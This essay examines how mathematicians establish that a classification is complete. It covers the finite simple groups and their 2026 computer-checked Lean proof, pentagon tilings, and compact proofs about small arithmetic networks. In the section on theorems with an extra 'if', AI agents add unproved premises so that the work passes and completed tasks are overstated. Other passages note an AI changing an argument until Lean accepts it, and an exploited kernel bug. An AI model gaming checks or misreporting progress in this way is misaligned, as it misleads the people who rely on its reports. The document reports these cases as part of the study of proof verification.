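If two proofs share a part, checking the rest twice can only help so much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the shared part has a 1% chance of containing a fatal error and that the remainder of each proof has a 5% chance, all independent of one another. Each proof then has roughly a 6% chance of failing. Two completely separate proofs with that failure rate would both fail about 0.35% of the time. With the shared part, the chance that both fail is

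0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0125

or about 1.25%. However careful the authors are with the remainder, the figure can't fall below 1%.

Even this is too generous, because the remainders are not independent. The review of the first volume in *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that assesses published mathematics, called the new proof a great improvement but "mostly based on the methods developed for the first proof". Several people worked on both proofs. Rewriting an argument in full is a good way to find a skipped step, a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or two articles that use a word differently, but a poor way to find a mistake that the author made years ago and still believes. Two teams describing the same neural network would have a similar problem if they started from a shared dictionary of features, since neither would be likely to find a mechanism missing from it.

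*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, now gives a computer-checked proof along the first-generation route. The second-generation proof therefore matters less than it did to someone who only wants to know whether the list is complete. It remains useful for people who want to understand why the list is complete, or to replace part of the argument with something shorter.

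### Proofs by other methods

Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, Bernd Stellmacher and Stroth lead a project that approaches the even groups from a different direction. In a group of matrices over the field of four elements, for example, Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon would typically start from an element of order 3, such as a diagonal matrix, whose centralizer consists of smaller blocks along the diagonal. Meierfrankenfeld and his colleagues start from the block-triangular matrices, which form the largest 2-local subgroups. Their major 2016 result determines the structure of most of these subgroups for a broad class of groups. The next step is to identify each group from its subgroups, and they have made progress on that too.

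Aschbacher's programme concerns the odd side and uses fusion systems. If G is a finite group and S is a subgroup whose size is the largest possible power of two, the fusion system records only how elements of G carry subgroups of S onto one another. Mathematicians can also define fusion systems without starting from a group, and Aschbacher is trying to classify all the simple ones. The working conjecture is that they all come from finite simple groups, apart from one infinite family. This classification would independently determine the fusion systems that nearly all the odd groups can have, but it could not replace the odd half of the new series because it would not identify the groups themselves.

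An argument by a different method can catch an omission that a rewrite would copy. If someone leaves a cover off the list of possible components, as happened with M22, a rewrite that reuses the list will skip the same case. An argument that starts from block-triangular subgroups divides the problem differently, so a group hidden in the skipped case would probably appear there as a configuration that matched nothing known.

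This independence also has limits. Tanaka expects any future proof to proceed by induction on the size of the group, as the existing ones do. Such a proof would rely on facts about the known groups, so an error in those facts could affect every route. The theory of fusion systems also depended on the classification at first. Bob Oliver used the classification to prove a key theorem, and so did Andy Chermak when he generalised the result in 2013. George Glauberman and Justin Lynd then showed how to do without it in a 2016 paper. Until then, using Chermak's theorem to check the classification would have been circular.

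If all three projects succeed, Solomon expects two substantially different treatments of most of the proof. He calls this a "belt-and-suspenders approach" and justifies it by the number of results that depend on the theorem. In 2018 he still knew of no second proof of the odd order theorem.

### What happens when the experts are gone

By 2015 Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon were all between 66 and 71, and perhaps nobody else alive understood the whole proof. Solomon said he did not know whether anyone had read all of it. Many younger mathematicians regarded the classification as finished, and reproving a known theorem is not an obvious career choice for someone who needs a job.

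Steingart (2012) calls the potential loss of the proof its "uninvention" in the historical study *A Group Theory of Group Theory*. Group theorists had passed on many of their techniques in person, at conferences and from teacher to student, and left much of this out of their articles. The articles would survive in libraries, but after the specialists died there might be nobody who knew which ones to read or how they fitted together. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell draw on her history in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* to argue that the theorem's standing as knowledge is essentially social.

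The specialists have responded by documenting the proof. In 2005 the mathematician Brian Davies complained that it had never existed in one place and that no single person could comprehend it. His article prompted Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon to write their 2011 outline, which guides readers through the original literature in about 350 pages. The new series contains most of the arguments themselves. Work on the series has also trained some successors, including Inna Capdeboscq, who once took a class from Solomon and became a co-author of the later volumes. Remmert and Waldecker are interviewing contributors and collecting their papers.

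The books address part of Steingart's worry, because a future reader will know where to look and in what order. It is less certain that there will be such readers. Tanaka thought the new quasithin proof was conceptually easier than what came before, but he was not convinced that more people could now read and understand the whole classification. Having people who understand it matters most when somebody finds a mistake. Harada and Solomon, who repaired the M22 omission, had both worked on the original proof.

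## The computer-checked proof of 2026 and the errors it exposed

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math completed a version of the first-generation proof in which a computer checked every logical step. The proof establishes that the list of finite simple groups is complete. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The agents found mistakes in the published articles, including a false step from 1986 in the proof of a theorem that the classification needs.

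The code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a statement and its proof as separate pieces of code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author. Authors can skip part of a proof by writing the placeholder "sorry", but Lean then records that the theorem, and everything that uses it, depends on an unproved claim. Mason's quasithin typescript could not have passed, because it would have needed "sorry" for the subcases it left untreated.

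### Twenty-four days

Formalizing a proof, which means translating it into such a language, used to take years. One team spent six years formalizing the odd order theorem and finished in 2012. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres, recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that formalizing his proof took about 20 work-years. He dates the change to 2026, when AI systems became able to read a paper and write the formal proof themselves.

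Some of the classification already existed in Lean. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that starts from a target theorem, finds the results its proof depends on, translates them, and repeats the process for the results they depend on. In about seven months it produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean, which cover the odd order theorem and several later results. The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心, 2026) reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* that Axiom took about 1.2 million lines from this project, whose code is named Qiuzhen-CFSG. Axiom also used Mathlib, the main Lean library, and Tau Ceti, a library written by AI.

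On 1 October Axiom's staff drew up a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and the first agents started on the tasks the next day. Some agents split theorems into smaller ones, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed a theorem nobody had proved yet could pass it on as a new task. Human mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles. The initial plan drew on 139 articles and books, but Cureton and colleagues list 715 for the finished project. Much of the work was therefore probably finding out what the proof relied on.

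By 10 October the agents had proved that the Monster exists and is simple. Three days later they were still producing code, but they completed only one planned proof task in a whole day. Each remaining problem turned out to contain many smaller ones, and nobody could tell how much of it was done. Group theorists had the same difficulty in 1980, when an 800-page draft made one case look nearly finished. Axiom divided the tasks further and required agents to explain how their smaller proofs would combine into the planned theorem.

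### Errors in the published record

When an agent fails to prove a published statement, the proof may be hard, the translation may be wrong, or the article may contain a mistake. Nie and colleagues point out that these cases can be difficult to tell apart at first. A counterexample to the original statement shows that the article contains a mistake.

Most of the mistakes that Axiom's agents found were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. Axiom also counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. They differ mainly in how much of the surrounding argument had to change:

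| Problem in the article | What it affects | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A slip, or a condition left out of a statement | Often only the statement itself | Correct the statement |
| A false lemma that a later step uses | The cases that depend on that step | Weaken the lemma and treat those cases another way |
| A false assumption in the proof of a true theorem | The whole proof of that theorem | Prove the theorem by another route |

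One false lemma, from Aschbacher and Smith's 2004 volumes on quasithin groups, equates two quantities. The agents tested it on SL₂(5), the group of 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 over a system of five numbers, and found that one quantity was 1 where the equation required 2.

SL₂(5) has 120 elements and is a double cover of the icosahedron's rotation group, which is simple. Covers can behave quite differently from the groups they cover. For example, the icosahedron's rotation group has 15 involutions, some of which commute with one another, but SL₂(5) has only one, the matrix that multiplies everything by −1. An author who thinks only of the simple group can easily write a rule that fails for SL₂(5).

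Replacing the equation with an inequality makes the lemma true. But Aschbacher and Smith had relied on the equality later in their 1,221-page proof, so Axiom's team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases. The quasithin theorem still holds, so the error doesn't undermine the second-generation proof, which adopts the theorem unchanged.

### Walter's argument and the group PSL₂(49)

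The most substantial of the 34 deviations concerns the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines O(G) as the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. G is unbalanced if it has an involution with centralizer C such that O(C) is not contained in O(G). In a simple group of even size, O(G) contains only the identity, so the group is unbalanced whenever the centralizer of some involution has a normal subgroup of odd size greater than one.

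The alternating group on seven objects is an example of an unbalanced group. One of its involutions swaps the first object with the second and the third with the fourth. The group is unbalanced because the cyclic permutations of the last three objects form a normal subgroup of size 3 in that involution's centralizer. The icosahedron's group is balanced because its involutions have centralizers with four elements, and a group of that size has no subgroup of size 3.

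The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups. The classification of finite simple groups needs it because normal subgroups of odd order in a centralizer make it harder to recognise the components there. John Walter published a proof in 1986. In one step, he took a simple group from a certain family, let an involution act on it, and extracted a simple group from the elements that commute with the involution. He assumed that the extracted group always belongs to the same family as the original.

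Axiom's agents found that PSL₂(49) violates this assumption. Its elements are the 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 whose entries come from the 49 numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers from 0 to 6, i² = −1, and arithmetic is modulo 7. A matrix and its negative count as the same element, which leaves 58,800 elements.

Replacing i with −i in every entry of a matrix is an involution acting on the group, because doing it twice restores the original. The matrices whose entries are all ordinary numbers from 0 to 6 are unchanged, and they form PSL₂(7), the simple group with 168 elements. Another 168 elements commute with the operation because their entries are all multiples of i, so the operation turns each matrix into its negative, but they contribute no further simple group. Unlike PSL₂(49), PSL₂(7) does not belong to Walter's family.

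The counterexample invalidates the step but does not refute the theorem. The mistake, which stood for forty years, differs in kind from the two defects that specialists had repaired earlier. The quasithin case had no finished proof, and the covers of M22 were missing from the list of cases. Walter's theorem was a known part of the argument and had a published proof, so checking only for missing cases or missing proofs would not have revealed the mistake.

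Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon. A theory of centralizer components that Solomon had developed in 1976 suggested a way around the false step. The agents then formulated and proved a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", which gives conditions under which the relevant simple group stays the same when one compares certain subgroups. Together with older theorems, this result implies the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Axiom published the argument in a 35-page paper.

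After the formalization, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter proof of the theorem that uses first-generation methods and doesn't need the new result. Specialists could therefore probably have repaired Walter's proof decades ago if anyone had noticed the problem. To notice it, somebody had to demand a proof of an assumption that had looked harmless. The repair still depended partly on experts who had worked on the original classification.

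### Theorems with an extra "if"

Early in October, Axiom's team discovered that some tasks that appeared finished were not. An agent would receive a theorem to prove, add a premise that made it easier, and prove the easier version. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid for the easier theorems.

Walter's argument shows how this could go wrong. Suppose an agent has to prove the Unbalanced Group Theorem and gets stuck on the step about Walter's family. It could instead prove "if Walter's family has the required property, then the Unbalanced Group Theorem holds". That statement might be correct, but it is useless because the family doesn't have the property. A list of completed tasks that included it would overstate the team's progress.

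The kernel cannot catch this because it only checks a proof against the statement that comes with it, so somebody has to compare that statement with the one in the plan. Once Axiom's team recognised the pattern, they deleted tens of thousands of lines of code that rested on unproved premises and reassigned the work.

The same premises could not have remained in the finished classification. A theorem with an extra premise can be used to prove the next theorem only if someone proves the premise or adds it to the next theorem as well. The final theorem, that every finite simple group is isomorphic to (has the same structure as) one of the groups on the list, has no such premise. Every assumption that an agent added must therefore have been proved or become unnecessary. The added premises slowed Axiom down and distorted its count of finished tasks, but they would have been much more dangerous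 in a project that reported its partial results and never combined them.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the Xena Project blog about Lean, set out what to ask when someone announces that a computer has checked a theorem. His post, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), appeared on 12 November and is mainly about code written by AI. The questions are, in order:

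1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The first question is whether the formal statement matches the intended claim, which a computer can't settle alone. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which should state that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement.

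Mistakes like this are common. In *Faults in our Formal Benchmarks*, Ammanmanchi and Bhat found mistranslated theorems or missing conditions in every collection of formal problems they examined. Nie and colleagues translated ten items without a review step and got six right. The website Artificial Wasteland, which is written by AI models, applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. According to *The Footprint Moved*, six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

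The statement of the classification takes work to read. The theorem fits in a few lines, but those lines name groups whose definitions must also be read. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them determine what the statement means, including the definitions of all the sporadic groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. He had not met anyone who said they had carefully checked these definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

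A successful proof guards against definitions that leave out a group they should include, but not against definitions that include too much. Suppose the code for the Monster accidentally defined some other group. The real Monster would still be a finite simple group but would no longer be on the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if an author defined a sporadic group as "any finite simple group outside the other families", the theorem would be trivially true. Someone who reads the 5,600 lines should therefore look above all for definitions that are too broad.

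Separate definitions of the same groups can help with this. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, wrote a Lean statement of the classification by hand, omitting the proofs, years before a formal proof existed. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructed eight infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, not including the Monster, and proved their sizes and simplicity. If someone proved that Höhn's groups and Tau Ceti's are the same, a mistake in either set of definitions would have to occur in both.

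The second question, whether the code compiles, may require unusual hardware to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Axiom's project is more than three times as long.

To answer the third question, one has Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on. The list usually contains three standard axioms, and any extra entry is a warning. The security company Trail of Bits used a fault outside the kernel to produce a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The list of axioms in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a fourth, which means that the proof also relies on Lean's compiler being correct. Axiom's classification theorem contains no "sorry" and depends only on standard axioms.

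*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. It recommends *Comparator*, a program that compares the theorem in the submitted code with a trusted copy of the statement and checks the proof in isolation from the rest of the computer. The comparison also exposes a premise added to the theorem.

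### The kernel bug of July 2026

The last of Buzzard's questions had become urgent in the summer. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the false result to an error in the kernel.

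The error involved definitions that refer to themselves through another definition, such as a family tree defined as a person together with a list of family trees. To process such a definition, the kernel builds a helper. If the contents of the original definition didn't use one of its parameters, the helper omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A nonsensical expression there could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's ordinary interface would have rejected the expression, so exploiting the error required sending the definition to the kernel directly.

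On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour. It was more troubling that nanoda, an independently written kernel, had also accepted the disproof. Nanoda didn't share the error, but the week-old version that Kumar used had a different one, and the disproof happened to exploit both. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the original error because that part of it was a translation of the official kernel. A second check was of little use where it had copied the first, as with the two generations of the classification proof.

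Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, concluded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that independent checkers had a poor record. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. His objection soon lost some of its force when a search with a specialised AI system from OpenAI found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of them. Because people had deliberately looked for these mistakes, the result shows that a second kernel can help, but not how often it would in practice.

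The longer-term remedy came in October, when *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) announced a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided a certain version of set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Another, con-ron, is a version of con-leche in a different programming language, so a fault in one language's compiler is unlikely to affect both.

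Some trust is still necessary. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and every kernel runs on software and hardware that could have faults. Lean's logic is a smaller worry. Logicians already knew that its rules are consistent exactly when ordinary set theory, with an added assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that the two systems also establish the same theorems across a part of arithmetic broad enough to express the classification.

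Size is a more practical limit. De Moura lists projects of 13 million and more than 50 million lines, along with proposals for over a billion, and writes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to this size. The largest proofs, which most need a second check, are therefore the hardest to check again.

### What people still have to read

Before 2026, anyone relying on the classification had to trust that every case had a finished proof, that the cited papers existed and that calculations such as the Schur multiplier of M22 were right. Formalization removes the need for that trust. An unfinished case leaves a gap in the formal proof, a false value fails the check, and a missing case prevents the final theorem from being proved. Formalization also reduces the risk of errors in the parts that both generations of the proof share, which rewriting the other parts could not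 do. The odd order theorem, for example, has a formal proof from 2012 and a separate Lean proof in *odd-order*, completed in July 2026.

People still have to read the theorem, the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions behind it and the list of axioms. That is about one line in 7,700 of the whole project, and the reader must know both Lean and the groups. Nobody needs to read the proofs to know that the list of groups is complete.

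But a checked theorem does not show that the articles that inspired it are correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn that an AI may change an argument until Lean accepts it, so that the formal proof no longer matches the written one. They also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, although people can settle the meaning of a particular statement. Axiom's agents had to change the argument at Walter's step because his version was wrong. A student who learns the subject from the old papers therefore needs the errata as well as the theorem.

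In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but fear that doing it as fast as possible would cause lasting damage. Speed is a particular problem for definitions, because agents can now write them much faster than people can read them. For finite simple groups, readers at least know exactly what the definitions are supposed to capture, which is not yet true for deception in a neural network.

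## Pentagon tilings, a list declared complete before it was

Richard Kershner of Johns Hopkins University announced in 1968 that exactly eight types of convex pentagon tile the plane, but other people later found seven more. In 2017 the French mathematician Michaël Rao proved that there are no types beyond these fifteen. Kershner's list was incomplete, whereas the gap in the classification of finite simple groups was in the proof, and that list never changed after 1983.

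### Which polygons tile the plane

A shape tiles the plane if identical copies of it, turned or flipped over as needed, can cover the plane without gaps or overlaps. A polygon is convex if all its interior angles are less than 180 degrees. Every triangle and every quadrilateral tiles the plane, and so do three types of convex hexagon.

No convex polygon with more than six sides tiles the plane. Kershner, in *On Paving the Plane*, a 1969 article, derives this from Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces in a flat network. If each tile has n sides and an average of k edges meet at a point, then over a large area

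k = 2n / (n − 2)

For n = 7 this gives 2.8, which is impossible because at least three edges meet at every such point. For n = 5 it gives 10/3, which does not rule out pentagons. Some pentagons still cannot tile the plane, including the regular pentagon. Its angles are 108 degrees, so three corners around a point leave a gap and four overlap.

The answer for pentagons is a list of types. In slides for a talk on his proof, Rao defines a type as all the pentagons that satisfy certain equations between their angles and between their side lengths, and that tile in the same pattern. Type 1 requires only that two neighbouring angles add up to 180 degrees. One example is a square with a pointed roof, like a child's drawing of a house. Copies placed side by side form a strip with a flat bottom and a zigzag top, and an upside-down strip fits into the zigzag.

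### From five types to fifteen

| Year | Finder | New types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Karl Reinhardt | 5 | 5 |
| 1968 | Richard Kershner | 3 | 8 |
| 1975 | Richard James | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | Marjorie Rice | 4 | 13 |
| 1985 | Rolf Stein | 1 | 14 |
| 2015 | Casey Mann, Jennifer McLoud-Mann and David Von Derau | 1 | 15 |

Reinhardt published his five types in his doctoral thesis. Each has a tiling in which some symmetry of the whole pattern carries any tile onto any other. According to *Convex pentagons that admit i-block transitive tilings* (Mann, McLoud-Mann and Von Derau, 2015), he showed that no other convex pentagon has such a tiling. He did not claim to have found every pentagon that tiles. According to Kershner, Reinhardt wrote that the same method could in principle complete the list, but that the work would be tedious and might produce nothing new. Kershner adds that everyone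 in the field thought the list was probably complete.

One reason may have been an expectation that any shape that tiles the plane can do so in this symmetrical way. Zong (2018), in *Can You Pave the Plane Nicely with Identical Tiles*, suggests that David Hilbert may have believed this in 1900, when he posed a related problem about solids. In 1928 Reinhardt said he would soon publish a proof, but in 1935 Heinrich Heesch found a non-convex counterexample. In the 1960s Heesch and a co-author published a detailed treatment of plane tilings. It contained no new convex tile, and they claimed it was complete.

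Kershner returned to the problem every five or ten years for about 35 years before he found a more convenient way to classify the possibilities. This classification led him to three new types, none of which can tile in Reinhardt's symmetrical way. His theorem states that a convex pentagon tiles the plane "if and only if" it belongs to one of eight types. Anyone can check the "if" part from drawings, since in each case eight or fewer copies form a block that repeats. He gave no proof of the "only if" part, because a complete one "would require a rather large book".

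Some readers took the theorem as proved. A piece in the December 1971 issue of the *Mathematical Gazette* ended by asking whether there were other pentagon tilings. The letter *Tessellations with Pentagons* replied by citing Kershner's theorems, "which are demonstrated in the article".

Martin Gardner presented Kershner's list in his *Scientific American* column in 1975. Richard James, a computer programmer, tried to find some tilings before looking at the list. He started from a familiar pattern of octagons and squares and discovered a ninth type. In its tiling, some corners lie partway along a neighbour's side. A tiling without such corners is called edge-to-edge, and Zong concludes that Kershner had assumed, without saying so, that the tilings were edge-to-edge.

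Kershner cannot have applied the assumption in every case, because his list includes type 3, whose tiling also has corners lying along sides. He treated those pentagons as hexagons with an extra corner in the middle of one side, and apparently overlooked other ways for a corner to meet a side. He also makes the assumption in his argument from Euler's formula, where he counts one edge for each side of a tile. This doesn't affect that argument's conclusion, since extra corners along the sides only make k smaller.

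Marjorie Rice also read Gardner's column. According to Nautilus' *Marjorie Rice's Secret Pentagons*, she had taken only one year of mathematics in high school. She worked through more than sixty cases, based on the ways corners can meet at a point, and found four more types. One of them tiles edge-to-edge, so Kershner had missed a type even within his restricted problem. Other mathematicians have since settled that problem. *Properties of Convex Pentagonal Tiles for Periodic Tiling* (2018) reports a proof that every convex pentagon with an edge-to-edge tiling belongs to one of eight known types. Kershner also counted eight types, but his list did not include Rice's.

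Rice's method was systematic but could not guarantee that she had found every type. The type Rolf Stein reported in 1985 satisfies the same angle equations as two of hers and differs from them only in its side lengths.

Mann and his colleagues used a computer to search for tilings made from a repeating block of pentagons, in which a symmetry of the tiling carries any block onto any other. They proved that each block size allows only finitely many types, then listed the types for blocks of one, two and three pentagons. The blocks of three included a new pentagon, with angles of 60, 135, 105, 90 and 150 degrees. They claimed completeness only for those block sizes, so their result didn't cover pentagons that needed a larger block or had no repeating tiling at all. They later extended the search to blocks of four and found nothing new.

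The last two types also contain far fewer shapes than the first. A pentagon's five corners have ten coordinates, and position, direction and scale account for four, so six numbers determine its shape. Type 1 imposes one equation and leaves five numbers free. Stein's type and the fifteenth leave none, so each consists of a single shape. Someone experimenting with pentagons could easily come across type 1 but would almost never hit on either of the other two by chance.

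### How Rao closed the list

In *Exhaustive search of convex pentagons which tile the plane*, Rao (2017) reduced the infinitely many possible pentagons to 371 cases and searched each one by computer. He did not assume that tilings are edge-to-edge or that they repeat.

The reduction starts from the points where corners meet. The angles around such a point add up to 360 degrees, or to 180 if the point lies along another tile's side. If we number the pentagon's corners from 1 to 5, we can describe each point by how many of each corner meet there. For example, (1,1,1,0,0) describes a point where one each of corners 1, 2 and 3 meet.

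Rao first proved that if a pentagon tiles the plane, it has a tiling in which every kind of point that occurs makes up a nonzero share of the points. If some kind is too rare for that, the tiling has arbitrarily large regions without it, and from these one can construct a tiling of the whole plane that never uses it.

The next step uses the fact that every tile has exactly one of each corner, so all five corners must occur equally often. Rao's slides illustrate this with three kinds of point:

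- a = (1,1,1,0,0)
- b = (0,0,0,2,2)
- c = (1,1,0,1,0)

Corner 3 occurs only at points of kind a, so the tiling must have one such point per tile. These points use up every corner 1 and every corner 2, leaving none for points of kind c. So the set {a, b, c} is impossible. The set {a, b} passes the test, with half a point of kind b per tile.

A program then listed every set of points that passes this test and allows angles between 0 and 180 degrees that add up to 540. In about 40 seconds, it found 371 sets of angle conditions, not counting rotations and mirror images. Of these, 251 determine all five angles, and the others leave at least one angle free to vary.

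For each set, a second program tried to build a tiling one tile at a time. When the known side lengths did not determine which of two corners lay further along a line, the program tried all three possibilities (the first, the second, or both at the same place) and added the corresponding equation or inequality to its conditions. It abandoned a branch when no tile fitted, when no convex pentagon could satisfy the conditions, or when the conditions placed the pentagon in a family on a list of 24. All 371 searches ended. If a convex pentagon outside those 24 families could tile the plane, one of the searches would have gone on forever, because there would always have been another tile to add.

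Fifteen of the 24 families are the known types, and four are special cases of those types. The remaining five contain no pentagons, but the program's numerical bounds could not exclude them, so Rao added them to the list by hand and dealt with them separately.

The proof also showed that every convex pentagon that tiles the plane can do so in a repeating pattern, which Mann and his colleagues had considered a reasonable conjecture. None of these pentagons needs a block of more than three tiles. The list had therefore been complete since 2015, but the people who completed it had no way to know that larger blocks would add no new pentagons.

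Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, independently reproduced "the most important half" of Rao's proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Pentagon Tiling Proof Solves Century-Old Math Problem* (2017). *There are only 15 possible pentagonal tiles*, a statement from Rao's employer, CNRS, goes further and credits Hales with verifying that the list is exhaustive. Rao released his code with the paper, as *Kitchen Tile Catalog Complete* (2017) notes, so anyone can examine the rest. However, Sugimoto wrote in *Rotationally symmetric tilings with convex pentagons* (2020) that the result did not yet seem to be settled.

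### One knot listed twice

A list can also be wrong because it contains the same thing twice. Mathematicians have compiled tables of knots since the nineteenth century. A knot here is a closed loop in space, and two drawings show the same knot if one can deform one loop into the other without cutting it. In 1973 Kenneth Perko found that two entries in Charles Newton Little's old table, both drawn with ten crossings, were the same knot. John Horton Conway had missed the duplication when he made his table several years earlier. The two entries, now called the Perko pair, still appeared in a later table by Dale Rolfsen, as 10₁₆₁ and 10₁₆₂.

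Little had a reason to think the two knots were different. In 1900 he claimed as a theorem that if you count each crossing in a drawing of a knot as +1 or −1 and add them up, you get the same total for every drawing of that knot, provided the drawings have no needless crossings. The Perko pair's two drawings give different totals, so by Little's rule they had to show different knots. They actually show the same knot, which makes them a counterexample to the rule.

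Rao could have made a similar mistake with the four special cases. One of them has its own equations and looks like a new type, but the only pentagon that satisfies them has three angles of 90 degrees and two of 135, and it already belongs to type 10. The fifteen types also overlap, and Sugimoto describes a pentagon that belongs to both type 1 and type 7. The overlap does not affect completeness, which requires only that every pentagon that tiles belong to at least one type.

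A duplicate makes the count too high, but it does less harm than a missing entry, because a property that holds for every entry still holds for every object. If two auditors gave different names to the same mechanism in a neural network, they would only waste effort checking it twice. Duplicates are also easier to look for, since both entries are on the list to compare.

### When a search finds nothing new

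Between 1918 and 1968, and again between 1985 and 2015, nobody found a new type of pentagon that tiles the plane. Anyone who took these gaps as a sign that the list was complete would have missed ten types the first time and one the second. From 2010 to 2013 one enthusiast found many pentagon tilings, all made from known types, and wondered whether this meant there was no fifteenth type.

As with the sporadic groups, how strongly a pause in discoveries suggests that the list is complete depends on where people have looked. James and Rice found five types within about two years of Gardner's column, after half a century in which specialists had found three. They had no special training in the subject, but they didn't share Kershner's assumption about edges. Methods that use the overlap between repeated searches to estimate how many types remain would have been unreliable here, because searches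 that share an assumption miss the same types.

Rao's conclusion rests on a proof that critics can check, not on how long people have searched. If it is wrong, there must be a mistake in the argument about rare points, the list of 371 cases, the tile-laying program or the nine extra families. Kershner's readers had no proof of completeness to check, so they could only confirm that each of his eight types does tile the plane.

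## Small arithmetic networks: explanations turned into proofs and later revised

A compact proof uses an account of a neural network's mechanisms to prove a bound on the network's performance without checking every input. Researchers have written such proofs for very small networks that do arithmetic. These networks are a favourable case for a completeness claim because their tasks have exact definitions and anyone can run the networks on every possible input. Even so, researchers have revised the published accounts of the networks' mechanisms several times since 2023.

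### A proof about the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has a single attention head and no neurons, and each was trained from a different random starting point. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

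The theorem about each network has the form

accuracy ≥ b

where accuracy is the share of all inputs that the network gets right. Its proof has two parts. A program calculates b from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. A wrong account of the network therefore makes b too low, but never too high. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic steps the program performs. At one extreme, a program can return b = 0 without doing any work. At the other, it can run the network on every input and return the exact accuracy.

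In the simple account that makes shorter proofs possible, the attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by one, and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. If the input is 5, 9, 21, 20, about 77% of the weight goes to 21 and nearly all the rest to 20, so the network outputs 21.

Because the head's output is a weighted average, the researchers could prove that the network gets an input right if it gets a certain set of simpler sequences right. These are all the sequences that have the same largest number and the same last number as the input, and that use at most one other number from it. For the example above, it is enough to check sequences made from 21, 20 and either 5 or 9. The program then has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four.

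| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check only pairs, with careful error estimates | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check only pairs, with one of those estimates left out | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally relied on more of the account and gave looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple description more closely. This pattern is the main reason to treat a bound as a measure of an account's quality. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a network's mechanisms, whatever method produced it.

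### Why small errors add up

A real network never matches its account exactly, and a proof has to assume the worst about the difference. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, except that the proof replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible rather than neutral ones.

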